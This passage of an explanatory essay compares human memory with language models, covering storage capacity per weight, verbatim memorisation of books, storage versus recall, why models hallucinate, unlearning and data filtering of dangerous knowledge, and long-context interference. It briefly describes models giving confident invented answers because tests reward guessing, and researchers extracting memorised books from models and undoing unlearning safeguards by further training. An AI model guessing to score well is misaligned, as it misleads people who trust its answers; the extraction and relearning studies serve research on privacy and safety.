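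To convert scores for remembering pictures into bits, Landauer imagined that the brain gives each picture a random code, and that people make a mistake when two pictures share a code. The better people score, the longer the codes must be. Brady and colleagues applied the method to their own results and got 13.8 bits for each object, plus two for telling it from others of its kind and two more for its state or pose. But they warned that these bits work like addresses and don't measure content. A score of 80 per cent on 100 landscapes gives the same number of bits as the same score on 100 coloured letters. The method therefore measures how well people can tell items apart, and they may know much more about each item than they need for that.

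Counting the brain's parts gives far larger estimates than Landauer's. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* describes an upper bound of about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, at roughly five bits each. That is 500 trillion bits, half a million times Landauer's figure. Merkle objected to such counts because the brain is highly redundant, so a synapse may add nothing to capacity. But Landauer's figure left out skills such as riding a bicycle. De Cheveigné (2025) also points out in *Graceful forgetting* that synapses may not be the only place memories are stored, and lists other candidates, including DNA and RNA.

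Estimates with a narrower scope are a little easier to interpret. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates that an adult has learned 12.5 million bits of information about how English works, nearly all of it the meanings of words. The estimate ranges from under 1 million bits to about 41 million.

However much human memory can hold, people take in very little of what reaches their senses. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate by Zheng and Meister that the senses deliver about a billion bits a second, while human behaviour expresses only about ten. Other researchers contest the second figure, arguing that it fits deliberate thought but leaves out the unconscious control of movement. But learning a fact from a page depends on deliberate thought, and the bottleneck there seems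 real.

### Remembering as rebuilding

People also remember things that never happened. In a test that Roediger and McDermott published in 1995, people study a list such as thread, pin, eye and sewing. Many later recall or recognise "needle", which was not on the list. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) describes one explanation, that related words activate the idea of a needle and people mistake that activation for a memory.

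Another account separates verbatim traces, which preserve the surface details of an experience, from gist traces, which preserve its meaning. When the verbatim trace is weak, people rebuild the experience from the gist and what they already know. For example, a clinic worker who remembers that a vaccine must stay cold may sincerely add that the freezer is the safest place for it, which fits the gist even though freezing ruins the vaccine.

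Other people can also introduce errors into a memory. Brady and colleagues note that an experimenter's suggestions easily interfere with the details of a visual memory, which is a serious problem for eyewitness testimony. And because retrieving a memory can alter it, someone who tells a story may change their own memory of it as well as give the listener a slightly wrong version.

### What forgetting is good for

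De Cheveigné begins with Funes, a man in a Jorge Luis Borges story who forgets nothing after a fall from a horse. It bothers Funes that a dog seen from the side should have the same name as that dog seen from the front a minute later. De Cheveigné then examines the case against keeping everything.

A brain's storage is limited, though nobody knows how close it comes to the limit. Searching takes more work as memories accumulate. Comparing every memory with every other takes about half a million comparisons for a thousand memories and half a trillion for a million. Old information also tends to matter less. If people always give half their attention to today and half to everything before it, today's events will get a quarter of their attention tomorrow and an eighth the day after.

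De Cheveigné suggests that the brain repeatedly summarises its summaries, much as a clinic might shorten a fridge's temperature log. If the fridge averaged 4 degrees over ten days and 7 degrees over the next twenty, staff can calculate the month's average of 6 degrees from those two averages, as long as they also kept the number of days. They can't work out whether the fridge froze one night. De Cheveigné accepts that discarded information is gone for good, so the choice of summary matters a great deal.

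Losing detail may even make a memory more useful. In Knowable Magazine, the researcher Wimber gives the example of someone bitten by a dog in a park. A memory that held every detail of the bite might not warn that person about a different dog in a different park. The neuroscientist Blake Richards says in the University of Toronto's *Why forgetting is really important for memory* that "the real goal of memory is to optimize decision-making".

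These arguments support having a gist more clearly than they support losing the original. De Cheveigné concedes that an organism with unlimited storage and the means to organise it might well want to remember everything, since it could keep both the summary and the full record. A hospital can already do something close to this by giving an AI system both a short dosing guide and the documents it summarises. The storage is cheap, but an old document that nobody deletes can still turn up in a search.

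Forgetting also roughly filters what people pass on, because details tend to be lost. This gives some protection against what Bostrom calls data hazards, where the danger lies in specific details, but hardly any against idea hazards, where the general idea is dangerous even without them. Forgetting can just as easily remove useful details, such as the instruction "never freeze the vaccine".

### Giving models the same tests

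Cao and colleagues tested language models on seven classic memory tasks. They mainly used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and repeated the tests on two small models with published weights, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The human results came from earlier studies.

In one group of tests, the model read at least 32 sentences that each placed a person in a location, such as a doctor in a library. It then judged whether particular pairings had appeared. Half of these pairings were false, combining a person and a place from different sentences. GPT-4.1 judged 99.1 per cent correctly when each person and place appeared in one sentence, and 91.5 per cent when each appeared in two.

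A larger experiment used made-up names for objects and places, with up to 20 facts about each name. As the number of facts grew, GPT-4.1 still recognised nearly all the true pairings of name and fact, but the share of false pairings it accepted rose from 17 to 53 per cent. In a 1983 study by Reder and Ross, people's false acceptances also rose, from 9 to 22 per cent, as the number of facts went from one to four. Nobody has tested people with 20 facts.

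The evidence that models form false memories as people do is weaker. GPT-4.1 studied 120 words from eight lists of related words, such as "thread" and "pin". It recognised every studied word, but it also accepted 11.4 per cent of the words that were related to a list but not on it, such as "needle", against 5.3 per cent of other non-studied words. Cao and colleagues count this as a human-like effect, but the other two models, Mistral and Llama, did not show it and rejected every such related word.

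Some other comparisons depend on how one reads the human evidence. GPT-4.1 became less accurate as the list of people and places grew from 32 to 40, which Cao and colleagues count as another similarity. But they also explain that in recognition tests on people, the effect of list length shrinks or disappears once researchers control for things like attention and delay, which would make GPT-4.1's decline a difference from human memory.

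The model also recognised words equally well wherever they appeared in a 12-word list, whereas people best remember those at the beginning and end. That human pattern comes mainly from recall tests and is weaker in recognition tests like the model's. Cao and colleagues describe the models' recall as nearly perfect, but their tests used old-or-new judgments, which measure recognition.

There is some reason to expect language models to resemble human memory. According to one influential account, human memory is adapted to predict what information a person will need next, a task similar to the next-token prediction that developers train language models to do. Cao and colleagues acknowledge, though, that very different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of errors.

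Wang and colleagues gave ten tasks to 50 people in the United States and to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and several much smaller ones. Some tasks involved repeating digits forwards or backwards. Others required people to track who had moved to which city, answer questions about a passage of about 600 words, or work out routes on a map they could no longer see. All nine models came close to a perfect score on all ten tasks. The models repeated 20 digits without a mistake, about three times as many as the average person managed.

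Telling the models to imitate a person with a limited memory made little consistent difference. The researchers then let each model write notes in only four labelled slots, following Cowan's estimate of working-memory capacity, and made it answer from those notes alone. This brought scores closer to the human range, especially on working-memory tasks. With digits, the similarity between one small model's spread of scores and that of people rose by 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1.

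When a model and a person both failed on the same string of digits, they often made different mistakes. Only 55 per cent of people's wrong answers had the right number of digits. For models instructed to imitate a limited memory, the figure was 87 per cent, because they typically repeated the whole string with one or two digits changed in the middle. Models with four slots often cut the string short. After one wrong digit, the chance of getting the next one wrong was 71 per cent for people, 56 per cent for models with instructions and 94 per cent for models with slots.

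The kind of error matters when people act on the answer. A pharmacist would probably notice if a batch number were missing two digits, but not if a single digit were wrong.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models could predict what readers would remember. They wrote four versions of each of ten fictional biographies, including one in simple language and one that gave the key facts twice. A hundred people each read one version and then answered questions without the text. The leading models, when given no memory limit, predicted that readers would get everything right. The best predictor was a small model, Llama 3 8B, with its memory limited to the four slots. Given two documents, it picked the one people remembered better about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

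A chatbot that overestimates its readers in this way could write accurate vaccine instructions that clinic staff can't remember. Usable fidelity in the reproduction-number formula would then be low, even though the chatbot's recall was complete.

### Memory or reading?

In most of these tests, the models didn't have to remember anything in the ordinary sense. Wang and colleagues took the passage away from people before asking questions, but in the basic version of the test they left it in the model's context window. People could also repeat 20 digits easily if they could still read them while answering.

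The same problem affects the delay in the word-list test. Psychologists give people arithmetic between study and test partly to stop them from rehearsing the words. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 arithmetic too, and it still recognised every studied word. But the arithmetic only added text after the list, which the model could still consult.

The four-slot test is a fairer comparison because the model loses access to the original and must rely on what it wrote down, but it still tests how well a model takes notes. Neither study tested how well a model's weights retain something it read during training, which would be closer to asking a person about a book they read last year. Calderon and colleagues did test facts in the weights. Without room to reason, the models scored far below the near-perfect results on lists in the context window.

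Whether a test measures recall from the context window or from the weights also affects what the result means for the spread of information. A model that can repeat a long document from its context window gives an exact copy to someone who already had the document or whose system could find it. Someone without access to the document depends on whether the weights contain the information and whether the model can recall it.

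## Measurements of what models store, retrieve and forget

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its error in predicting each next token of the training text, and researchers can measure that error in bits. Suppose a web page lists a drug's starting dose as 5 milligrams, and the model assigns "5" a probability of one in eight. The error is three bits, the same as for a choice among eight equally likely options. If training raises the probability to one in two, the error falls to one bit, and the weights have gained two bits of information about the dose.

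Training on one page changes a model's weights only slightly, and training on other pages may undo the change. A model therefore retains a fact better if it appears often in the training data, and a larger model has more capacity to store it.

A model can get better at predicting text by learning general patterns as well as by remembering particular passages. It can learn from leaflets for thousands of drugs that a number and a unit follow the words "starting dose", but it can learn the number for a particular drug only from pages about that drug. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) counts as memorisation only the bits a model saves when encoding a passage beyond those a good general model of the language would save. By this standard, producing a text doesn't prove that a model memorised it. For example, a model that gives the right value for 2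 to the power of 100 may have seen the answer or worked it out.

### How many bits fit in a weight

Researchers can measure storage exactly only if they know how much information the training text contains. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented biographies for up to 20 million people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. Nearly all the details were random, so one person's details didn't help predict another's. A birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities contains about 16 bits of information, and a university chosen from 300 contains about 8. One person's details contain roughly 47 bits in total.

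They trained models from scratch on these biographies and used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. This minimum was about two bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. At that rate, a model with 100 million weights could hold the details of roughly four million people. When each fact appeared 100 times, storage fell to one bit per weight.

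When seven eighths of the training text was junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful information as they did without the junk. Putting the name of a source, such as wikipedia.org, in front of the useful text reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold, because the models learned which sources were rich in facts. When each useful fact appeared 1,000 times, the junk did little damage even without these labels.

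Morris and colleagues instead used random strings, which contain no patterns. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 options, or 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. They trained models with between 100,000 and 20 million weights on larger and larger collections of strings. The models memorised small collections completely, but as the collections grew, the amount they stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. One model with 6.9 million weights reached its limit at about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 strings.

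Storing the weights at twice the precision doubled the file size but raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) also used random data but arrived at only 0.78 bits per weight for its own family of models. The capacity of a weight therefore depends on the design of the model and on the task. Multiplied out for a trillion weights, the estimates differ widely:

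| Source | Training material | Bits per weight | Capacity of a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 1,000 appearances per fact | 2 | 250 gigabytes |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 100 appearances per fact | 1 | 125 gigabytes |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.6 | 450 gigabytes |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random data | 0.78 | 98 gigabytes |

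Landauer estimated that a person stores about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. At face value, a model with a trillion weights could hold about 800 to 3,600 times as much.

The comparison is very loose. Nobody has measured how many random strings a trillion-weight model can memorize, and the figure of 3.6 bits per weight comes from models with at most 20 million weights. Landauer's estimate measures how well people tell things apart after a brief look, whereas the models went over the same material repeatedly. An estimate based on synapses gives the brain an upper bound of 500 trillion bits, more than a hundred times the model's estimated capacity. The safest conclusion is that large models can hold far more facts than anyone could deliberately learn.

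It is more useful to compare a model's capacity with the amount of text it trains on. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. Ordinary text takes fewer bits to store than random strings because it is much more predictable, but the model still has to lose most of the detail.

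Morris and colleagues saw this happen when they repeated the experiment using web text with duplicates removed. Once there was more text than a model could memorise, it started to get better at predicting text it had never seen. They suggest that a model without room for each passage has to store what passages have in common. With enough text, the models completed passages from their training data no more often than new ones. The results also imply that nobody can reliably tell, from a modern model's prediction errors alone, whether an average passage was in its training data. This is reassuring about a private detail that appeared once on one web page, but an average result doesn't rule out that a model memorised a particular passage.

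### Obscure facts need large models

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested what models store by asking them 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The 93 models with published weights ranged in size from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights. Each tenfold increase in weights raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points.

Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, even though small models have improved very quickly at other things. On some general tests, a model with 7 billion weights from 2026 matches one with 70 billion from 2023. Li's explanation is that developers can find more compact ways to build a skill into a model, but a fact such as the year a particular museum opened can't be worked out from other knowledge, so the model has to store it. Even if general knowledge narrows the date to 500 plausible years, the model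 still needs to store about nine bits to pick the right one.

The hardest questions required a model to name a computer scientist's field and one real piece of that person's work. Even the model with 1.6 trillion weights couldn't reliably do this for researchers with only 10 to 50 citations.

A small model that anyone can download and run may therefore reason well but lack obscure details. Lacking them reduces what Bostrom calls data hazards (risks from specific details) more than idea hazards (risks from general ideas). It offers little protection if the model can search the web. Li's test also doesn't distinguish between a fact missing from the weights and one the model fails to recall.

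### Word-for-word memorisation

Exact wording is harder to retain than a fact, but models retain some texts almost completely. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They applied the usual 100-token test to overlapping passages of each book, calculating the probability that a model given the first half of a passage would produce the second half exactly. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 90 per cent would get all 50 right about once in 200 attempts (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). The researchers counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least one in a thousand.

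They also tested books from 2025, which were too recent for the models to have seen. Only copyright notices and popular quotations passed the threshold, so chance doesn't explain the matches in older books.

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of passages across the collection of nearly 200,000 books from which the 200 came. But it had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Passages that it would complete correctly at least half the time covered 43 per cent of the Harry Potter book, compared with 0.12 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel. Given the opening words, the model could generate a nearly exact copy of the whole Harry Potter book.

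Repetition explains part of this. Models from several companies had memorised the same passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain famous quotations that many websites reproduce. Smaller models also generally memorised less. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 49 per cent of *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from other companies had memorised 4 and 6 per cent, so a developer's training choices also make a large difference.

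Chatbots that companies run on their own computers are harder to test because outsiders can't see the probabilities. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) therefore compared the original books with the text that four commercial models produced. Their measure, near-verbatim recall, is the share of a book's words that appear in the output in the right order and in long matching stretches. They joined stretches separated by only a few differing words, then discarded any under 100 words.

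On request, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel and xAI's Grok 3 produced 70.3 per cent. Most runs with other books produced 10 per cent or less. A low percentage can still be a lot of text. The 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 produced was about 3,700 words. These results mostly come from the most productive run for each book and model, so they show what is possible rather than what usually happens.

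Tests that require exact wording also miss passages that a model can reproduce with small differences, which rarely matter to someone who wants the content. For one model with 32 billion weights, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* found that 1.42 per cent of Wikipedia passages were extractable word for word, and 2.57 per cent when small differences were allowed.

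Harry Potter is an extreme case because so many people have copied and quoted it. Memorisation in weights should therefore spread famous texts, which were already easy to find, more than it spreads a procedure in one obscure thesis, unless a developer's data repeats the thesis many times. Cooper and colleagues suppose, as a cautious estimate, that people have downloaded Llama 3.1 70B a million times. If so, each of those downloads contained a nearly complete Harry Potter novel, which matters in copyright cases.

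A model can also reproduce a text's content without its wording. In one run, none of GPT-4.1's output counted as a match for *A Game of Thrones*, but it included the book's characters and retold its events in new sentences. For most harmful or useful information, retaining the content matters more than retaining the wording.

### Facts that a model stores but can't recall

Calderon and colleagues have made the most careful attempt to separate storage from recall. They asked 13 models ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and collected more than four million graded answers. The strongest models had stored nearly all the facts but failed to recall a quarter to a third of them when they answered without reasoning, the text a model generates to work through a question.

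Calderon and colleagues used a much stricter test for recall than for encoding. A model passed the encoding test if it could supply the fact in either of two tasks that included the original passage. To pass the recall test, it had to answer each of four questions correctly most of the time, two asking for the fact directly and two in reverse. If a model had an independent 93 per cent chance of passing each question, it would pass all four only 75 per cent of the time (0.93⁴ ≈ 0.75). The stricter test therefore accounts for some of the gap between encoding and recall.

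The standard can't explain which facts the models failed to recall, since it was the same for every fact. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 per cent of facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5 per cent from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6 per cent of the popular ones and 63.3 per cent of the rare ones. The strongest models had encoded most of the rare facts but often failed to recall them when asked. Researchers had usually attributed errors about rare facts to a lack of room in the model.

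The reversal curse is a second kind of recall failure, in which a model trained on "A is B" has difficulty answering a question about B whose answer is A. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of the encoded facts when asked directly and 74 per cent when asked in reverse. But when Calderon and colleagues offered four possible answers to choose from, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Recognition was easier than recall for the models, as it is for people. The link in the other direction must therefore have been in the weights, although many people had taken the reversal curse to mean that models store a fact in only one direction.

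The effect can make a model seem less likely to reveal private information than it is. A model might fail to identify who lives at a certain address but give the address when prompted with the person's name.

Reasoning helped models designed for it recover 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. It helped with at most 20 per cent of the facts they hadn't encoded. This supports the view that reasoning mainly helps a model find what it already stores, since models that were only deducing or guessing the answers should have done better on the missing facts. Reasoning also helped most where recall was weakest. For GPT-5, it cut the gap between direct and reverse questions from nine percentage points to two. The strongest models still failed to recall 11 to 12 per cent of the facts.

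Increasing a model's size helped storage more than recall. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts missing from the model fell from 85 per cent at 1 billion weights to 23 per cent at 27 billion. As that share fell, failures of recall became more common, reaching 40 per cent without reasoning.

These were single facts from an encyclopedia, a source developers tend to favour in training. That helps explain why the models did so much better here than on Li's hardest questions. Some of the wrong answers in Li's test may also have been failures of recall.

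The models did much better when they were given the text around a fact, so someone who already knows much of the context may retrieve more of what a model has stored than a beginner who asks a bare question. This would favour specialists, such as a pharmacist checking a rare drug interaction or a person with relevant training who intends harm. Reasoning reduces that advantage because the model can supply some of the context itself.

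### Why models guess

People who can't recall something often say so, but a model may instead give a confident wrong answer, which researchers call a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Part of the explanation concerns the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A model can learn to spell words it has rarely seen because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so each one has to appear in the training text. The proportion of facts that appear there exactly once gives a rough estimate of how much is missing. If a birdwatcher has made 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species seen only once, about one in five later sightings will probably be of a new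 species. By the same reasoning, if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. It has learned to write sentences that state a date, but it can't work out the right date from a pattern.

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Guessing a birthday at random therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance, because the guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit.

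"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests state how confident a model should be before it answers. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a right answer would earn one point, a wrong answer would lose nine, and "I don't know" would score zero. A model that is 80 per cent sure would lose one point on average by answering (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), while one that is 95 per cent sure would gain half a point. The paper also argues that hallucination is avoidable, since a simple program can answer the questions in its database and decline the rest.

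To decline the right questions, a model must judge which ones it can answer, and training it on new facts can impair that judgement. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, trained seven models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights on new facts. All seven then answered more questions correctly, but six became worse at judging which questions they could answer. The worst affected, a model with 3 billion weights, improved from 39 to 51 per cent correct, while its judgement fell almost to chance. A second round of training, aimed at judgement, repaired the damage in all seven. A developer who trains a model on a corrected drug dose may therefore also need to retrain it to judge when to answer.

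In the reproduction-number formula, a hallucination reduces usable fidelity without reducing acceptance, because an invented dose looks as convincing as a real one. Hallucinations also make models less reliable for harmful purposes, because a person who can't tell an invented step from a real one will waste time and materials on it, though a specialist might notice the error.

### Making a model forget

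Developers may want to keep dangerous or private information out of a model, especially before they publish its weights, because they can't take back copies that others have downloaded. They can leave the information out of the training data or try to remove it after training, which researchers call unlearning.

Unlearning takes less compute, but its success is hard to verify. According to *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), researchers usually judge it by scores on standard forgetting tests. A low score is ambiguous because the model may still store the facts but fail to recall them. *ConceptGuard* (2026) treats unlearning as a candidate solution rather than a settled one for much the same reason.

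To check whether a model has really lost its knowledge of a topic, researchers can train it a little further on that topic. If its ability comes back almost at once, the knowledge was probably still there. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that this kind of training could consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred steps at most.

Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data filtered to remove documents containing terms linked to dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of documents. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a second program, which restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

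The filtered models did poorly on a biology test used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, but showed no measurable loss on unrelated tests. They also resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the removed topic, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after training. A likely reason is that a filtered model has to learn the material from scratch, while a model after unlearning often only has to recover it.

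Results on unrelated tests are weak evidence about neighbouring subjects, where useful knowledge is most at risk. *ConceptGuard* points out that filtering out a concept with both harmful and harmless uses removes the harmless ones too. A model that has read nothing about how a virus spreads would be little help to someone developing a vaccine against it. O'Brien and colleagues also chose to remove too much rather than too little.

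More precise filters might reduce this drawback. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens because unwanted material often appears in otherwise harmless documents, and removing whole documents can discard good text. This mixing also makes it difficult to remove all the unwanted material. Early language models sometimes picked up knowledge that their training data didn't seem to contain. Most leading developers now do at least some basic filtering.

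*DETER* (2026), one of two projects from late 2026 that intervene during training, combines filtering with active suppression of the topic while the model is learning. This more than doubled resistance to relearning compared with either filtering alone or a common unlearning method, and did limited damage to other abilities. The largest models had only 1 billion weights, so it is unclear whether the result holds for models hundreds of times as large. *DETER* used medical knowledge as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, which shows that the technique can suppress information people need just as effectively.

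The more concepts developers remove from a finished model, the more they risk making it forget other things too. To avoid this, *Pristine Models* (2026) encourages a model to learn unsafe knowledge in a separate branch that developers can detach. But the knowledge didn't separate well by itself, and the researchers had to control the division explicitly. If the approach works at scale, a developer could in principle give vetted researchers the complete model and everyone else the version without the branch.

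A model that never learned a dangerous fact can still use it if someone provides it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could draw on the missing information when it was in the context window, as it would be after a web search. Some safeguards added after training helped prevent this, but none of those tested withstood further training combined with supplied text. Filtering therefore offers much more protection when the information is hard to find elsewhere.

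## Tests of recall in long texts: length, interference and confusion

A fact in a model's context window is usually easier to recall than one in its weights, but the model still has to find it. If a nurse pastes a patient's whole record into a chat and asks for the current dose of a drug, the model finds the dose through attention, a calculation it repeats for every token it writes. The calculation scores each earlier token on how well it matches the information needed next, converts the scores into shares that add up to 100 per cent, and blends the tokens' contents in those proportions. The larger a token's share, the more it affects the next word of the answer.

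### How entries compete for attention

The conversion uses the exponential function, so each extra point of score multiplies a token's influence by about 2.7. A target that scores 5 points above every other token therefore has e⁵, or about 148, times the influence of any one of them. Its share of the attention depends on how many of these distractors there are:

- 10 distractors: 148 ÷ (148 + 10) = 94 per cent
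- 1,000 distractors: 148 ÷ (148 + 1,000) = 13 per cent
- 100,000 distractors: 148 ÷ (148 + 100,000) = 0.15 per cent

The stored record of the target is intact even among 100,000 distractors, but the model draws very little of its answer from that record. To keep a 94 per cent share, the target would need a lead of about 14 points instead of 5.

Real models do better than this example, which has only one attention head, the unit that makes one such comparison. A large model has many heads in each of its many layers, and one head can narrow down the candidates for another. Even a small share of the attention can be enough if the distractors have nothing in common and roughly cancel out. A model that reasons before answering can also copy out the likely candidates and compare them in a much shorter text.

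The example also gives every distractor the same score, which is its least realistic feature. A few similar entries can draw more attention away from the target than a long unrelated text. If 100,000 tokens of unrelated text each score 15 points below the target, the target keeps 97 per cent of the attention. If ten old entries for the same drug each score one point below it, the target keeps 21 per cent.

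### One needle, eight needles and many documents

Context windows have grown quickly. According to Chroma, a company that works on search for AI systems, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro introduced a window of a million tokens in early 2024, and Meta's Llama 4 later reached ten million. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra accepts 1,050,000 tokens, according to *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a million for the model of that name. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, put *War and Peace* at about 753,000 tokens, so either model could take in the whole novel at once.

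Mai and Attia (2025) point out in *HELM Long Context* that a model can accept a long text without using it well. The best-known test of this is the needle in a haystack. Researchers insert one sentence into a long text about other things and ask the model for the fact in that sentence. Because the rest of the text is unrelated, few tokens compete seriously with the target. Chroma's *Context Rot* notes that leading models were already close to perfect on this test in 2025, but it also reports that the 18 models it examined became less reliable as their inputs got longer, even on simple tasks.

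A harder test places several similar items in the text. They are easy to find, but the model also has to tell them apart. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* describes a long artificial conversation in which the user repeats a request and the model has to reproduce one particular reply. In the eight-needle version, the user might ask eight times for a poem about the sea, and the model would have to reproduce the sixth poem.

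A model's score at finding one "needle", or planted item, in a long text is a poor guide to its score at finding eight. CodingFleet, a software vendor's blog, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent with one needle at a million tokens and 74 per cent with eight. Gemini 3 scored 99 per cent with one needle. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5 per cent with eight.

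The eight-needle scores have risen sharply but unevenly during 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, from July, reports that the model scored 54 per cent at a million tokens, about twice the score of Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 96.3 per cent for texts of 512,000 to a million tokens and 100 per cent for texts half as long.

| Model | Eight-needle score near a million tokens | Reported by |
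|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.5% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% | CodingFleet |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.3% | Google DeepMind |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 54.0% | Google DeepMind |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | OpenAI |

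Comparisons between companies are rough because Google uses its own version of the test and measures at exactly a million tokens, while OpenAI covers a range of lengths and reports each model's best result at any level of effort. But Astra beat its predecessor by more than 20 points on the same test. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI may have "vanquished" a long-standing problem with long texts.

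Reasoning over a long text is harder than finding something in it. The GraphWalks test, for example, gives a model a long list of links between points. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 at a million tokens when it only had to find the points linked directly to a given one. When it had to follow the links outwards step by step, where an early mistake can spoil the rest of the search, its score fell from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million. These results come from Agentpedia, a website about AI models, which took them from Anthropic's own documentation.

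### Old values that get in the way of new ones

Some texts can contain many more competing items than the eight poems. A hospital record might contain hundreds of blood pressure readings for one patient, all in the same format, with only the last one current. Psychologists call it proactive interference when earlier learning disrupts the recall of something newer, as when someone gives their old phone number by mistake.

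In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested language models for this. They gave each model a stream of updates to 46 categories. The value for "visual art" might be Braque, then Pollock, then Basquiat, with updates to other categories in between. At the end, the model had to give the latest value in each category. Wang and Sun varied the number of values per category from 3 to 400.

Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of values, so each doubling, whether from 10 to 20 or from 100 to 200, lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. Most medium-sized models had fallen to about zero by 400 values, although the largest models were still fairly accurate. The wrong answers were mostly older values from the right category. As the number of values grew, the wrong answers came from further back in the text, and eventually some models began to produce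 values that had never appeared.

Adding values also makes the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version with a fixed length. The text always contained all 46 categories, but the model had to report on only some of them. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly perfect when asked about two categories and got less than 5 per cent right when asked about all 46. Length can't explain that difference, but the test is imperfect because it varied the number of answers the model had to produce while keeping the number of old values in the text the same.

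The size of a model's context window didn't predict how well the model resisted interference. Instructing the model to disregard every earlier update to a category improved accuracy by less than ten points, and errors clustered around the place where the instruction appeared. The researchers got much better results by inserting a fake exchange in which the user asked for the current values and the assistant answered, as if that task were finished, and then presenting the remaining updates as a new task. With this method, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with 150 values per category as it normally did with 30 to 45.

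People seem to cope differently. Their recall of the latest value gets worse at first and then levels off, according to a 2009 study by Oberauer and Vockenberg that Wang and Sun cite. The explanation is that people detach an outdated value before they store its replacement. A person still wouldn't necessarily beat a model at the test itself, because someone who can hold about four chunks in working memory won't keep track of 46 categories by ear without taking notes.

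Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used a similar stream but asked for either the first or the latest value in each category. With 3 values per category, the 39 models they compared averaged about 94 per cent on both questions. With 300, the models got 25 per cent of the first values right and 3 per cent of the latest. All 39 resisted interference better when recalling the first value. In comparable experiments, people more often show the opposite pattern, with new information displacing old.

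The gap between recall of the first value and recall of the latest varied widely between models. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, gave the first value correctly every time, even with 300 values, but ranked 35th of the 39 models on the latest. Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly as good at one as at the other. Larger models were better at recalling the first value, but size made little difference to recall of the latest, whereas Wang and Sun had found that it helped. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that the results differ because they tested a wider mix of designs, including many models that use only part of their weights for each token.

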